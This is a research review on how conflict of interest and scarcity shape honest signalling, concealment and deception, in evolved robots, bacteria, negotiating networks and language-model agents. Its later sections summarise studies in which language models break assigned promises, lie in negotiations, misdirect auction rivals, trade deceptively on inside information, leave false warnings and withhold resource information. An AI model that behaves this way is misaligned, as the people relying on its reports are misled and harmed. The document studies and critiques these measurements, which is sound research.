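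Reliability rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58 across the 150 populations). Relatedness therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in reliability, and populations with the same relatedness still differed a good deal. Foraging scores also rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.64), but did not differ significantly between the two highest levels of relatedness.

Relatedness improved foraging through communication by lamp. To test this, the team evolved robots that could light up but could not see blue light. Among these robots, relatedness had no significant correlation with scores (0.12).

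Related robots lit up more at the food and less elsewhere, but the total amount of lighting did not change significantly with relatedness, so counting signals alone would not have revealed this result. Populations that lit up more tended to forage worse when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and better when they were clones (0.88). In a repeat of the experiment that deducted 0.04 points for each step with the lamp on, reliability still rose with relatedness, but total lighting rose as well.

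Researchers can also look for information in the wrong feature of a signal. In the simulations of *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* (2023), senders could vary the strength of a signal to indicate which site held food, but after 25,000 generations they did not vary it consistently. Forcing every signal to the same strength left foraging unchanged, so receivers were not relying on strength to find the food.

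### Whether the unrelated robots deceived one another

Floreano and colleagues called the unrelated robots' behaviour deceptive. Mitri later concluded in a thesis that the robots had concealed information by suppressing their signals, and had not evolved to deceive each other. In this report's terms, the question is whether the lamps misdirected other robots or merely stopped helping them.

The way the robots' lighting evolved favours concealment over misdirection as the explanation. The robots came to light up less often, with the largest drop near the food. If misdirecting rivals had been the main advantage, we would expect the robots to light up more often away from the food than they had at random. The light also seems to have remained slightly useful as a guide, since in Mitri's analysis the robots with the best average score were mildly attracted to it. The evidence for this is weak,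 because robots anywhere from moderately repelled to moderately attracted did about equally well.

Concealment alone does not explain why the lamps lowered scores, because a robot that receives no useful information should do about as well as one in an arena without lamps. Mitri attributes the loss to the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, which spent a net 1% of their time at the food, compared with 29% for robots with the best response. But leaving these robots out would raise the average score by only about 2%, roughly half of the 4.7% loss.

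The blind robots in the 2011 experiment raise the same problem. At relatedness 0, they scored higher than the robots that could see blue light. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to robots in the blind groups giving away information about the food that sighted robots had evolved to suppress. That explains why the light was more reliable in the blind groups, but not why they scored higher, since blind robots could not use the information. The light probably led some sighted robots to the wrong places, so misdirection may partly explain their lower scores, even though concealment was the main change.

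False signals may not last long, because receivers can evolve to ignore them. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (2025) uses a mathematical model of plants that warn their neighbours of attacks through shared fungi. A plant can gain from a false alarm because the neighbours it competes with waste resources on defence. But selection then favours plants that ignore alarms, so the dishonesty is only temporary in the model. The robots' attraction to blue light declined similarly but did not disappear, perhaps because the light was still slightly useful.

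### Bacteria that stop signalling

Relatedness has a similar effect on signalling in living organisms. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (Popat, Pollitt and colleagues, 2015) studies *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium whose cells release signal molecules. When a cell takes up enough of these molecules, it produces more of them and releases enzymes that digest nearby proteins. Each cell uses its own resources to make signals and enzymes, but its neighbours share the resulting food, so a cell can save resources by producing less of both.

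The researchers grew the bacteria in a medium where growth depended on these enzymes. They started each of ten small cultures with one, two or ten founder clones, for high, intermediate or low relatedness. After a day of growth, they pooled the cultures and picked new founders from the mix, so cultures that had grown better contributed more founders. The team repeated this for 20 rounds, about 120 generations, with five independent lines at each level of relatedness.

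Signalling and enzyme production fell below their starting levels in the lines with ten founders, rose in the lines with one founder, and did not change significantly in those with two. The rise in the one-founder lines, where relatedness was high, helps to rule out the possibility that signalling was declining in every line and simply fell fastest in the ten-founder lines. Low relatedness could have produced that pattern because it also meant a larger effective population, in which selection works more efficiently.

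Like the robots, bacteria from the low-relatedness lines both signalled less and responded less to signals, which the researchers tested by adding synthetic signal.

Earlier theory had predicted something closer to misdirection at intermediate relatedness, with cells signalling heavily to make others produce enzymes while producing few themselves. This strategy could have helped such cells grow. A mutant that neither signalled nor responded outgrew normal cells in a mixed culture, and its advantage increased when the researchers added synthetic signal to imitate this coercion. Yet the team found no sign that coercion had evolved. They suggest this is because taking up the signal makes a cell produce more of both signal and enzymes. A single cell therefore can't easily evolve to signal more while responding less. The robots had no such link between signalling and response, because separate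 connections controlled their lamps and their tracks.

The bacterial experiment strengthens the case that relatedness matters, but it provides little evidence about crowding. The bacteria saved resources by not making signals and enzymes, whereas the robots' light used no resources and harmed them only by attracting other robots.

### How much of this is due to crowding

The Lausanne researchers attribute the robots' concealment to competition around the food. This is plausible, but their experiments did not isolate the effect of competition. They varied relatedness and selection but kept the number of places at the food fixed within each study, with eight places for ten robots in the first two studies and six places for eight robots in the third. Comparing the studies doesn't help much, because the groups and the food sources also differed in size.

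Crowding could create the conflict. Suppose that robots never push each other and that they share the food's eight places equally once it is full. Up to eight robots can then feed without reducing each other's feeding time. When a ninth arrives, each robot can feed only 8/9 of the time, and with all ten there, only 4/5. Feeding becomes zero-sum once the food is full, because the ninth and tenth robots gain only what the others lose.

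Competition to become a parent gives a robot little reason to hide food from its nine companions, so crowding is the more likely cause. All 1,000 robots compete to be among the 200 parents, which could create some conflict even with unlimited room around the food. But if a robot's light helps a companion into the top 200, the robot that drops out will almost always be from another group.

A direct test would repeat the 2009 experiment with room at the food for four, eight or all ten robots. If crowding causes the concealment, information should fall most with four places and stay near the level reached with random lamps when there are ten places and little pushing. If it fell as much with ten places, crowding could not be the main cause. Mitri's thesis proposes a related experiment with several food patches. Robots might then do best by heading for moderately bright areas, where others have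 found food but there is still room. The thesis leaves open how this would affect signalling.

*Signalling and the Evolution of Cooperative Foraging in Dynamic Environments* (Torney, Berdahl and Couzin, 2011) simulated foragers in a turbulent flow that moved the food around, and varied the size of the food source and the speed of the flow. Some foragers could call others to food, which lowered the caller's fitness by a fixed amount. Signalling survived among unrelated foragers when both source size and flow speed were intermediate. A forager that called others gathered them around it, and if it later lost the food, their calls could lead it back. Revealing food can therefore benefit a selfish agent if it is likely to need the same help soon. However, the simulated foragers took up no space and did not use up the food, so the model leaves out crowding.

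Silence can also evolve without crowding if signalling uses energy. *Emergence of Swarming Behavior* (2016) introduced five silent agents into a population of simulated foragers that used signals to move together. The silent agents saved energy while still benefiting from the others' signals. Their descendants gradually replaced the signallers, and the swarming disappeared. The Lausanne robots had no such reason to stay dark in the main experiments, where producing light carried no energy penalty.

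Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, removed the conflict of interest by evolving pairs of simulated robots with identical genomes, scoring them as a team, and giving them a food zone large enough for both. When the robots had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped using their signal completely. Without the compass, three separate runs in a small arena reached similar scores, but the robots in one of them did not use the signal. The robots had nothing to gain from hiding food, so a conflict of interest cannot explain why the signal went unused.

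The closest evidence on the amount of food comes from pied babblers, group-living birds with a call that brings others to a feeding patch. In field experiments, they tended to call when the food was abundant and easy to share, as the crowding explanation predicts. But they also called more when their group included inexperienced young birds, so both crowding and the benefit of helping affected their behaviour.

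## From shared reward to rivalry in learning and negotiating agents

The Lausanne team changed the conflict between its robots indirectly, by varying their relatedness and how parents were chosen. With agents that learn from reward, a researcher can change the conflict directly by changing the reward alone. Condorelli and Furlan varied the degree of conflict in their scout-and-partner game, and the messages carried less information as the conflict grew. Only the scout had useful information to share in that game, whereas in a negotiation both sides have something to reveal and both lose if they fail to agree.

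### Selfish and prosocial negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each type was worth 0 to 10 points an item to each agent, and neither agent could see the other's values. The agents took turns proposing a division, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If the turns ran out first, neither got anything. The limit varied at random between 4 and 10 turns, because with a fixed limit an agent could have learned to hold out until the last turn and then make a lopsided offer.

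The agents could also exchange strings of arbitrary symbols, which had no meaning at the start of training. These messages were not binding, so they were cheap talk. The researchers could turn off either the symbol channel or the proposal channel. With the proposal channel off, an accepted proposal still decided who got what, but the agent that accepted it could not see it. Each selfish agent's reward was its own points, while each "prosocial" agent's reward was the pair's total. In the terms used for the two foragers, selfish agents gave their partner's payoff a weight of 0 and prosocial agents gave it a weight of 1.

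The table gives the pair's joint score as a share of the highest possible, averaged over 20 training runs.

| | Symbols only | Symbols and visible proposals | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 75% | 87% | 77% |
| Prosocial agents | 99% | 92% | 95% |

Selfish agents did no better when they could exchange symbols than when they had no communication channel. They mostly repeated a single symbol, and one of them, apparently at random, ended up with all the items. They did trade when they could see each other's proposals. In one game the pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry, which agent A valued at 8, 7 and 1 points each and agent B at 8, 3 and 2. A first asked for three peppers, four cherries and four strawberries, although there was only one strawberry. By the fourth turn B was asking for four peppers and one cherry. That division gives B 35 points and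 A 37, a total of 72 out of a possible 77.

Because Cao and colleagues changed only the reward between the two rows, the comparison is good evidence that self-interest kept cheap talk from carrying information in this game, but much weaker evidence that the selfish agents learned to hide anything. Their symbols never acquired a meaning, unlike the robots' light, which guided others to food before selection suppressed it. The selfish agents may also have had no use for honest messages, since an agent that can claim the whole pool unseen doesn't need to know its partner's values.

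Crawford and Sobel's theory allows vague but truthful messages when interests differ only slightly. The paper overstates the theory by claiming that it predicts this result because no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. The hidden proposals probably matter as much as the conflict of interest here, because a selfish agent could send any message and still take everything.

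To test what the symbols revealed, the researchers trained a classifier to guess each agent's hidden values from the messages and the item pool. With both inputs blanked out, it guessed correctly 20% of the time. Between prosocial agents, the messages raised its accuracy to 81% for the second mover but only 26% for the first mover. The second mover had become the speaker, and the first mover listened and worked out the division. For selfish agents, the figures were 25% and 21%. The fully cooperative listener therefore revealed about as little as a selfish negotiator, and a researcher who examined only the listener might have concluded that it was hiding its preferences.

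Sharing the reward protects an agent only if its partner shares it too. In another experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners, of which one or five were prosocial. When the agent was selfish and could communicate with its partners only through visible proposals, it took between 76% and 88% of everything it valued from anonymous prosocial partners. When each partner carried a name tag, the agent learned which ones it could exploit and took between 95% and 100%.

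### Testing whether a message changes anything

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what the receiver does. They trained agents on simple games with two-way cheap talk and found cases where messages predicted the sender's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Such signals can arise as a by-product of the task and the network's architecture, so a correlation between an agent's messages and what it observes or does doesn't prove that it was trying to inform or mislead anyone.

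Most of the measures in use when they wrote detect only signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

Σ *p*(*a*, *m*) ln [ *p*(*a*, *m*) / ( *p*(*a*) *p*(*m*) ) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of messages and actions, and it is zero when messages and actions are unrelated. The same formula, applied to the *other* agent's next action, looks like a test of whether that agent is listening. Suppose a sender uses two messages equally often, and the receiver goes left 90% of the time after one and 10% of the time after the other. The formula gives 0.37, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two equally common actions.

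But the test can miss a receiver that responds to every message. Suppose the layout of the field changes from game to game, so that the correct response to the first message is to go left in half of the games and right in the other half. Across all the games, each message then precedes a left turn half the time, so the formula gives zero.

Lowe and colleagues therefore propose the *causal influence of communication*, a measure based on intervention rather than observation alone. In each test game, the researcher holds the situation fixed, feeds the receiver every possible message in turn, and records how the probabilities of its actions change. The researcher applies the formula within that game, weighting each message by how often the sender would use it there, and then averages the results over games. In the example with the changing field, this gives the correct 0.37.

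The weighting makes concealment harder to study. If the sender always repeats one symbol, as the selfish negotiators mostly did, the causal influence is zero even if the receiver would have responded to an informative message. A researcher can test for this by giving the receiver messages that the sender no longer uses. If they change its behaviour, the receiver still responds to messages even though the sender has stopped conveying information. Similarly, unrelated robots still drove towards blue light when they were hiding their food.

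Evidence that messages influence a receiver also doesn't show that they harm it. To establish misdirection, a researcher has to compare how well the receiver does with the messages and with the channel blocked. The Lausanne team made this kind of comparison using blind robots, and among unrelated robots the blind ones did better.

### Rivals outside the team

Competition can also make agents communicate better, if the agents talking to each other are on the same side. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2020) used a guessing game for two partners. One partner sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. The other asks questions and has to name two of these attributes. The researchers then had two such teams compete.

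| | Other team right | Other team wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Own team right | +*R* | +*R* |
| Own team wrong | −100*R* | −10*R* |

In some versions, each team could also overhear the other's conversation or see its task. Competing teams became more accurate, including on new objects, and developed informative languages sooner. The researchers included a team without rivals that received the larger penalty for every mistake, to check that the larger penalty alone didn't explain the gains. They also tested each trained team without any input from its rival, so that eavesdropping could not inflate its score.

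Partners in this game always received the same reward, so the rivalry between teams gave them no reason to hide anything from each other. Teams also had little reason to hide anything from their rivals, because both teams could win *R* and the conversation that a team overheard was about a different object. Liang and colleagues call this competition for performance and distinguish it from zero-sum competition for a finite resource. Their result shows that rivalry between teams need not create rivalry within them, but it does not show what a team would do if its rival could benefit from listening.

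### Promises broken for gain

Language agents already have a language, so researchers need not ask whether messages acquire meaning and can instead ask when an agent stops doing what it said it would. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, most of them from 2025, in six one-shot games for groups of three to five. The prompt told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, then asked for its actual move. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

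The researchers assigned the promises, so that every model had the same incentives to break them. For each combination of promises, they sorted the ways a model could break its own into four classes, according to who would gain and who would lose if the others kept theirs.

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Outcome for the group | How often models chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | no worse | 72.9% |
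| Selfish | rises | worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | does not rise | better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | no better | 19.3% |

In the fishing game, three fishermen each catch up to five fish, and if the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Suppose the agent has promised to catch two and the others have promised to catch four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. Catching one fish instead saves the lake and earns the agent one fish, so breaking the promise is a win-win. Catching none also saves the lake but earns the agent nothing, so it is altruistic. Catching more than two changes nothing, because the lake would collapse anyway.

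Selfish deviation requires a different game, the public goods game, in which three players have five tokens each. The game multiplies their total contribution by 1.5 and splits the result equally among them. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5 tokens. If one player promises five tokens but contributes none, and the other two still contribute everything, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

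Behavior classified as sabotage may often be a mistake or a failed gamble rather than malice. If the others have promised to catch six fish between them, an agent that promised two and takes five destroys the lake and loses its own catch. An agent might also back out of volunteering because it hopes somebody else will step in, which the classification counts as sabotage if nobody else has offered.

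The overall promise-breaking rate of 56.6% is less alarming than it looks, because an agent that ignored its own promises would break somewhat more of them. If such an agent always picked the move with the highest payoff given the others' announcements, and every promise were equally common, it would break about half of its promises in the three games with two options and about five sixths in the three games with six options, for an average of 67%. GPT-5-mini matched these rates in groups of three, breaking 50% of its promises in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game. The rate therefore depends heavily on how many options a game offers.

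The four classes are more informative because they show how models respond to different incentives. On average, models took a profitable deviation about twice as often when it did not harm the group. This may reflect reluctance to hurt others, but the two classes mostly occur in different games. Every profitable deviation hurts the group in the public goods game, while none does in the volunteering game. A cleaner test would vary the harm to others within one game while keeping the agent's own gain the same.

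Payoffs vary within each game as the announcements change, while the rules and prompt wording stay the same, so the study supports a causal claim that payoffs affect when models abandon an assigned promise. It provides little evidence of misdirection, because the experiment had no other agents to mislead. The model also did not choose to make the promise, and the prompt told it to maximise its payout. Shi and colleagues expect that models which break assigned promises would also break their own, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

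They also conclude that most promise-breaking happens without the model remarking on it. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. In 49.6% of cases the reasoning never mentioned the promise, and in another 4% it mentioned the promise without acknowledging the change. The models differed widely. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano left the promise out more than 80% of the time, compared with 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Qwen3-235B. Even counting both kinds of case as unaware, only four of the nine models were unaware in most of their broken promises.

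An explanation that leaves out the promise is also weak evidence that the model failed to notice it, since the prompt asked for only brief reasoning. Some recorded explanations don't match the recorded moves. In one published example, Qwen3-30B's explanation supports keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five.

### Lying and the share of the pie

In a real negotiation, the other side hears the claims and can act on them. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate with one another in exercises adapted from business-school courses. Each side has a private fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail. The "pie" is the value a deal adds beyond the two fallbacks combined, and each side's share of it measures how well that side bargained. A language model counted the lies in each transcript, and the researchers checked its judgments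 against those of other models and human raters.

In deals covering several issues, such as a job's salary, start date and location, agents that lied more than their opponents also got a larger share of the deal's total value. Each additional lie per message, relative to the opponent, went with an additional 3.23 percentage points. A difference of one lie per message is very large, however. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.575 lies per message, and a difference of that size went with about 1.9 percentage points (3.23 × 0.575), or about $190 more on a deal worth $10,000.

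This is a correlation. The analysis controlled for which models were negotiating, so the result isn't simply due to stronger negotiators lying more. But a model may bargain more aggressively in some conversations than in others, and then both lie more and concede less. Consistent with this explanation, agents that the judge rated as having better reputations than their opponents got less of the pie, by a similar amount (1.8 points per standard deviation).

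The sample also covers only the 3,270 deals in which both sides did better than their fallbacks. If lies led some opponents to refuse a deal, the estimate leaves out that loss. Models could also do well without lying much. GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-Fast had the best overall results with about 0.2 lies per message, while Gemini-3-Pro told 0.4 per message and came seventh.

Zhu and colleagues also compared these deals with zero-sum haggling over a single price. In the models' standard configuration, 12 of the 13 models lied more when only the price was at stake, and the average rose from roughly 0.19 to 0.32 lies per message. o4-mini-high's rate rose from 0.06 to 0.47, while Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.24. When the researchers gave the models extra prompts for tracking the negotiation and planning their tactics, GPT-5 also lied less in the price haggling.

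This is consistent with rivalry increasing lying, but the exercises differed in more than their payoffs. The price exercise was a homeowner's negotiation with a contractor, while the others concerned a job offer and a patent-style licence for an invention. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling encourages lying because its arguments are hard to check. A contractor can invent costs, and a homeowner can invent a cheaper quote. The price exercise was also zero-sum only over how the gains were split, since both sides lost if they failed to agree. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to vary how far the two sides' interests conflict while keeping the story and the opportunities for unverifiable claims constant.

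### Competition observed and competition varied

Many studies of language agents don't vary the level of conflict between agents. *Do Language Models Deceive?*, presented at a 2026 workshop, reports that models bidding in art auctions behaved deceptively in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to. They feigned disinterest or tried to misdirect other bidders, and their private reasoning differed from what they told the others.

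Theory predicts this. A bidder that reveals how much it wants a painting invites others to drive up the price, much as a forager that reveals a patch of food attracts others to it. But the 44% comes only from competitive interactions, so we can't tell from it how much the competition contributed. The models may make misleading statements nearly as often when they have nothing to gain. They also labelled their own tactics, so the 44% depends partly on what a model calls "strategic misdirection".

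The same caution applies to other games that put models directly into competition. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models were deceptive by default, and explicit permission to deceive made them more so without helping them win. In hidden-role games, such as the one in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), some players have to hide who they are in order to win. Deception in such a game shows that a model can play a deceptive role, but it shows little about how much of the deception is due to rivalry.

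*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a related objection to an experiment in which a model plays a stock trader under pressure to make money. The model acts on inside information and behaves deceitfully, although the prompt never tells it to lie. The paper argues that the experiment supplied the role and the goal behind this behaviour, and so doesn't show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. Changing the instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging also substantially changed how often the model made the illegal trade.

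This objection is serious for anyone asking what the models want. It matters less for studying how a task affects concealment, because the goal in the prompt is what researchers need to vary. If the same model conceals more with a rival goal than with a shared one, and nothing else differs, the goal caused the difference, even though the prompt supplied it.

One such comparison found a higher rate of deceptive messages among agents with shared goals than among rivals, contrary to the expectation that rivals lie more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could talk freely. When the agents' goals were fully aligned, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% when they competed and 19.31% when the group had a mixture of goals. These percentages count only messages that were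 sent, so agents that responded to competition by falling silent would look more honest.

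## Shared resources and scarcity

The GPT-5.4 agents in that simulation also had to keep a shared store of food and water from running out, unlike agents bargaining over a price. A stock that regrows, such as the fish in a lake, can give everyone more if everyone holds back, whereas restraint can't enlarge a fixed prize. Each user still gains by taking a little extra, and gains more if the others can't tell who took it. The Lausanne robots also shared a food source, but it could get crowded without ever running out, so restraint would have saved nothing for later.

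### One false report in a fishery

Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tons and starts full. The fish they leave each month double by the next, up to that limit. If *S* is the stock at the start of a month and *H* is the total catch, the next month starts with

min(100, 2(*S* − *H*))

The agents can sustain a catch of at most 50 tons a month, or 10 each, because the 50 tons they leave refill the lake. Each agent would then get 120 tons over a year. If they emptied the lake in the first month, each would get 20 tons and nothing afterwards.

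Suppose one agent takes 15 tons in the first month. The second month starts with 90 tons, so the group can take only 40 if the lake is to recover. If the agent admits the extra catch, the others can make it skip that month's fishing while they take their usual 10 tons each. If it reports 10 tons, the others don't know who overfished, and all five cut their catch to 8.

| First month | Overfisher's catch over the year | Each other agent's catch | Group total |
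|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overfishes | – | 120 | 600 |
| One overfishes and admits it | 115 | 120 | 595 |
| One overfishes and reports 10 tons | 123 | 118 | 595 |
| All five overfish and report 10 tons | 115 | – | 575 |

Once the fish have been caught, lying about overfishing only shifts losses from the overfisher to the others. The overfisher ends up with 8 tons more than if it had told the truth, and each of the others ends up with 2 tons less. The group is harmed because being able to lie gives agents an incentive to overfish. An agent that has to admit overfishing loses 5 tons by doing it, while one that can hide it gains 3. If all five agents act on that incentive, they have to stop fishing for a month, and each ends the year worse off than if they had all held back.

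This assumes that the agents can see how many fish are left. If they rely on reports alone, they keep taking 10 tons each, and the shortfall doubles every month. The stock falls to 90, 80, 60 and then 20 tons, and they empty the lake in the fifth month. Five hidden tons therefore end the fishing for everyone, including the liar, who gets 49 tons instead of 120. Information about the stock seems to help language agents too. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents that received it depleted their common resource less and lied less.

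However, agents who see only the stock can't tell who took too much, and when growth varies, they may not be able to tell whether anyone did. If the fish multiplied by 1.8 one month instead of 2, an honest group would also find 90 tons in the lake. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave language agents a similar shared stock that grew each cycle by a random factor between 1 and 3. Only the leader saw what each agent had taken, and it wrote the report that the others read. A leader could therefore hide its own overuse, although rivals could point it out in later cycles, once the earlier figures became available. Electing leaders still raised the groups' welfare scores by 55.4% and their survival time by 128.6%. These averages don't measure how often leaders lied, but they show that a group can do well even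 when one member has a good opportunity to lie.

### Scarcity and open conflict

Early evidence on scarcity among learning agents concerns fighting. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a game called Gathering. Each apple was worth one point and grew back after a delay that the researchers varied. An agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed its rival from the game for a while. Firing earned no points, so its only use was to leave the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly. They did not learn to attack when apples were too plentiful for one agent to keep up with.

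These agents could not send messages, and Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often the agents fired. The experiment therefore shows that scarcity can lead to open conflict, but not whether it also leads to concealment. The game also differs from the fishery because each apple grew back on the same schedule no matter how many the agents took. They had nothing to gain from restraint, and making apples scarcer brought the game closer to a contest over a fixed prize.

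Researchers still use Gathering, for example in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026). Later work with language agents has not found that scarcity affects them all the same way. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents gathered energy from a simulated landscape, the balance between sharing and attacking depended on the model. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spent energy to stay active and earned it by doing jobs. Cutting the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round shortened the time that the larger models stayed active. Three small models stayed active throughout, and in the cooperative version two of them earned more per unit of energy spent than they had when jobs were plentiful. The paper's tentative explanation is that a shorter list made the good jobs easier to spot.

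### Silence in place of lies

The simulation by Shi and colleagues combined a shared stock with rivalry and the freedom to say nothing. Four agents gathered food, water and gold in four regions arranged in a ring. Their common settlement started with 10 units of food and 8 of water, used one unit of each per round, and died if either ran out. Without deliveries, the water would run out after eight of the ten rounds. Agents saw discoveries and threats only in their own region and relied on one another's reports for the rest.

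In each round, an agent wrote a private plan and could then send one public and one private message. After reading the others' messages, it moved, gathered, delivered what it was carrying, or stayed put. Only the one-sentence goal given to each agent varied. Aligned agents had to keep the settlement alive, and competitive agents had to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one that had to visit every region. No prompt mentioned deception, honesty or strategy. Each type of group played 50 games, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds (one agent playing one round).

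| | All aligned | Mixed | All competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive share of messages | 28.65% | 19.31% | 21.65% |
| Messages per agent per round | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Deceptive messages per 100 agent-rounds | 23.25 | 14.20 | 7.95 |
| Agent-rounds with premeditated deception | 4.75% | 10.15% | 24.65% |
| Agent-rounds with impulsive deception | 20.10% | 12.20% | 6.15% |
| Premeditated rounds with no deceptive message | 61.1% | 85.2% | 92.9% |
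| Settlements that survived | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Deception counts as premeditated if the agent stated it in its private plan, and as impulsive if the agent sent a deceptive message after a plan that didn't mention it. The competitive agents sent fewer than half as many messages as the aligned ones. Gathering made up 71% of their actions, compared with 56% for the aligned agents, and they made deliveries about half as often.

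Multiplying two rows of the table gives separate rates for planned withholding and planned lying. Agents planned to hold something back, and then sent no deceptive message, in 2.9% of rounds in aligned groups, 8.6% in mixed groups and 22.9% in competitive groups. They planned a deception and then sent a deceptive message in 1.5% to 1.9% of rounds in all three. Planned withholding was therefore about eight times as common in competitive groups as in aligned ones, while planned lying was about as common in both.

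This complicates the claim that competition makes agents lie more. Competition did make these agents less forthcoming, but mostly in a way that doesn't show up in a count of false messages. The ranking reverses if premeditated and impulsive rounds are combined, with some deception in 30.8% of competitive rounds and 24.9% of aligned ones.

The competitive agents may have had little reason to lie. Like the forager at its patch, they needed a false report only when staying silent might not keep the others away. Silence was often enough, because the others couldn't see into a distant region and needed time to walk there. A false report could also starve the settlement, which the competitive agents needed too.

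Shi and colleagues propose that planned deception takes whatever form the rules allow. In their repeated games with compulsory announcements, agents planned false commitments. In the settlement simulation, where agents could stay silent, they planned to withhold information. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The earlier games also spelled out every payoff and labelled their stages as plan, announcement and action, which may have prompted the agents to think about announcing one thing and doing another. A better test would be to run the settlement simulation again with a compulsory report each round. If the agents had been withholding information in place of lying, the competitive ones should then lie much more.

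### Mistakes, scoring and the choice of model

The high rate of deception among aligned agents is probably due largely to mistakes. About four in five of their deceptive rounds were impulsive. In one game played by the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, an aligned agent began in a forest with one unit of food and no water, and immediately reported that it had found three units of water there. It had no rivals to mislead, and a teammate who believed the report could have wasted a trip.

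The scoring adds to the problem by making talkative, cooperative agents look worse than selective ones. It counts second-hand reports as fabrications even when they are true, and agents that talk a lot have more of them to pass on. It is also lenient about omissions. An agent that reports the water it found but leaves out a coming drought counts as truthful, because it never claimed that nothing had happened.

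Fabrication also rose as the games went on, from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 32–41% in the last, a two- to sevenfold increase depending on the type of group. Shi and colleagues link the rise to the settlement's shrinking stocks but acknowledge that other things changed at the same time. The random events became harsher, the end of the game came closer, and second-hand news probably built up.

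These results are evidence against falling stocks as the main cause of fabrication. In the aligned groups, fabrication had reached 31% by the third round, when routine consumption had used only two of the eight units of water. Aligned groups also fabricated more than competitive groups in nine of the ten rounds, yet their surviving settlements finished with more than twice as much food. Researchers could isolate the effect of scarcity by varying the starting stock while keeping the events and the number of rounds the same.

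The main results come from one model, GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning effort setting. In supplementary runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 29.75% of messages were deceptive in aligned groups and 25.12% in competitive ones, and competitive agents again sent fewer messages (0.21 per round, compared with 0.80 in aligned groups). However, the supplementary figures for GPT-5.4 are 32.44% and 17.51%, while the main results give 28.65% and 21.65%. The message volumes and survival rates match, so the researchers probably scored the same games in two different ways. Aligned groups have the higher deception rate in both versions, but the size of the gap differs, as does the rate of premeditation among competitive agents, which is 42% in one version and 25% in the other.

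### Deception and survival in other simulations

Deception was rare in *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world where language agents search for food, have offspring and die. They can message their neighbours, take energy from them, and leave written notes that others find later. Cooperative acts such as giving energy away were much more common than conflict or deception. However, one agent left a note called "FoodWarning1", which warned that food was sparse in the south. In its private reasoning, the agent said it wanted to keep others away and have a clear path to the food.

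A language model found these cases by tagging the agents' logs. This method is better at detecting thefts and false notes than silence, so the low count is good evidence that these agents seldom lied, but weaker evidence that they seldom concealed anything. The difference from the settlement simulation may also be due to the choice of model, since *TerraLingua* used a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

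*TerraLingua* reports more aggression and territorial behaviour when food was plentiful, and concludes that moderate scarcity helped agents coordinate by making joint strategies more valuable. This conflicts with what Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. However, agents in the plentiful world also received a record of the past 20 steps, while those in the standard scarce world received a record of only one step. A third condition allows a fairer comparison because it combined scarce food with the 20-step record. Populations there lasted 755 steps on average, against 419 with plentiful food, so abundance still seems to have done some harm. But the experiments tested only one level of scarcity, so they can't show that moderate scarcity is better than severe scarcity. Individual agents were most aggressive in another scarce world, where they could write notes but not read them, which suggests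 that shared records may matter as much as the food supply.

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a fixed food supply. A robot run by a language model lived with two simulated humans, and each of the three started with 15 units of food that could not be replenished. They could give food to one another or take it, and anyone who went a day without food could starve. Across five models with three runs each, the researchers recorded only two cases of deception, both by DeepSeek-R1 (0.67 per run). That model committed 4.33 ethical violations of all kinds per run, while GPT-4o committed none.

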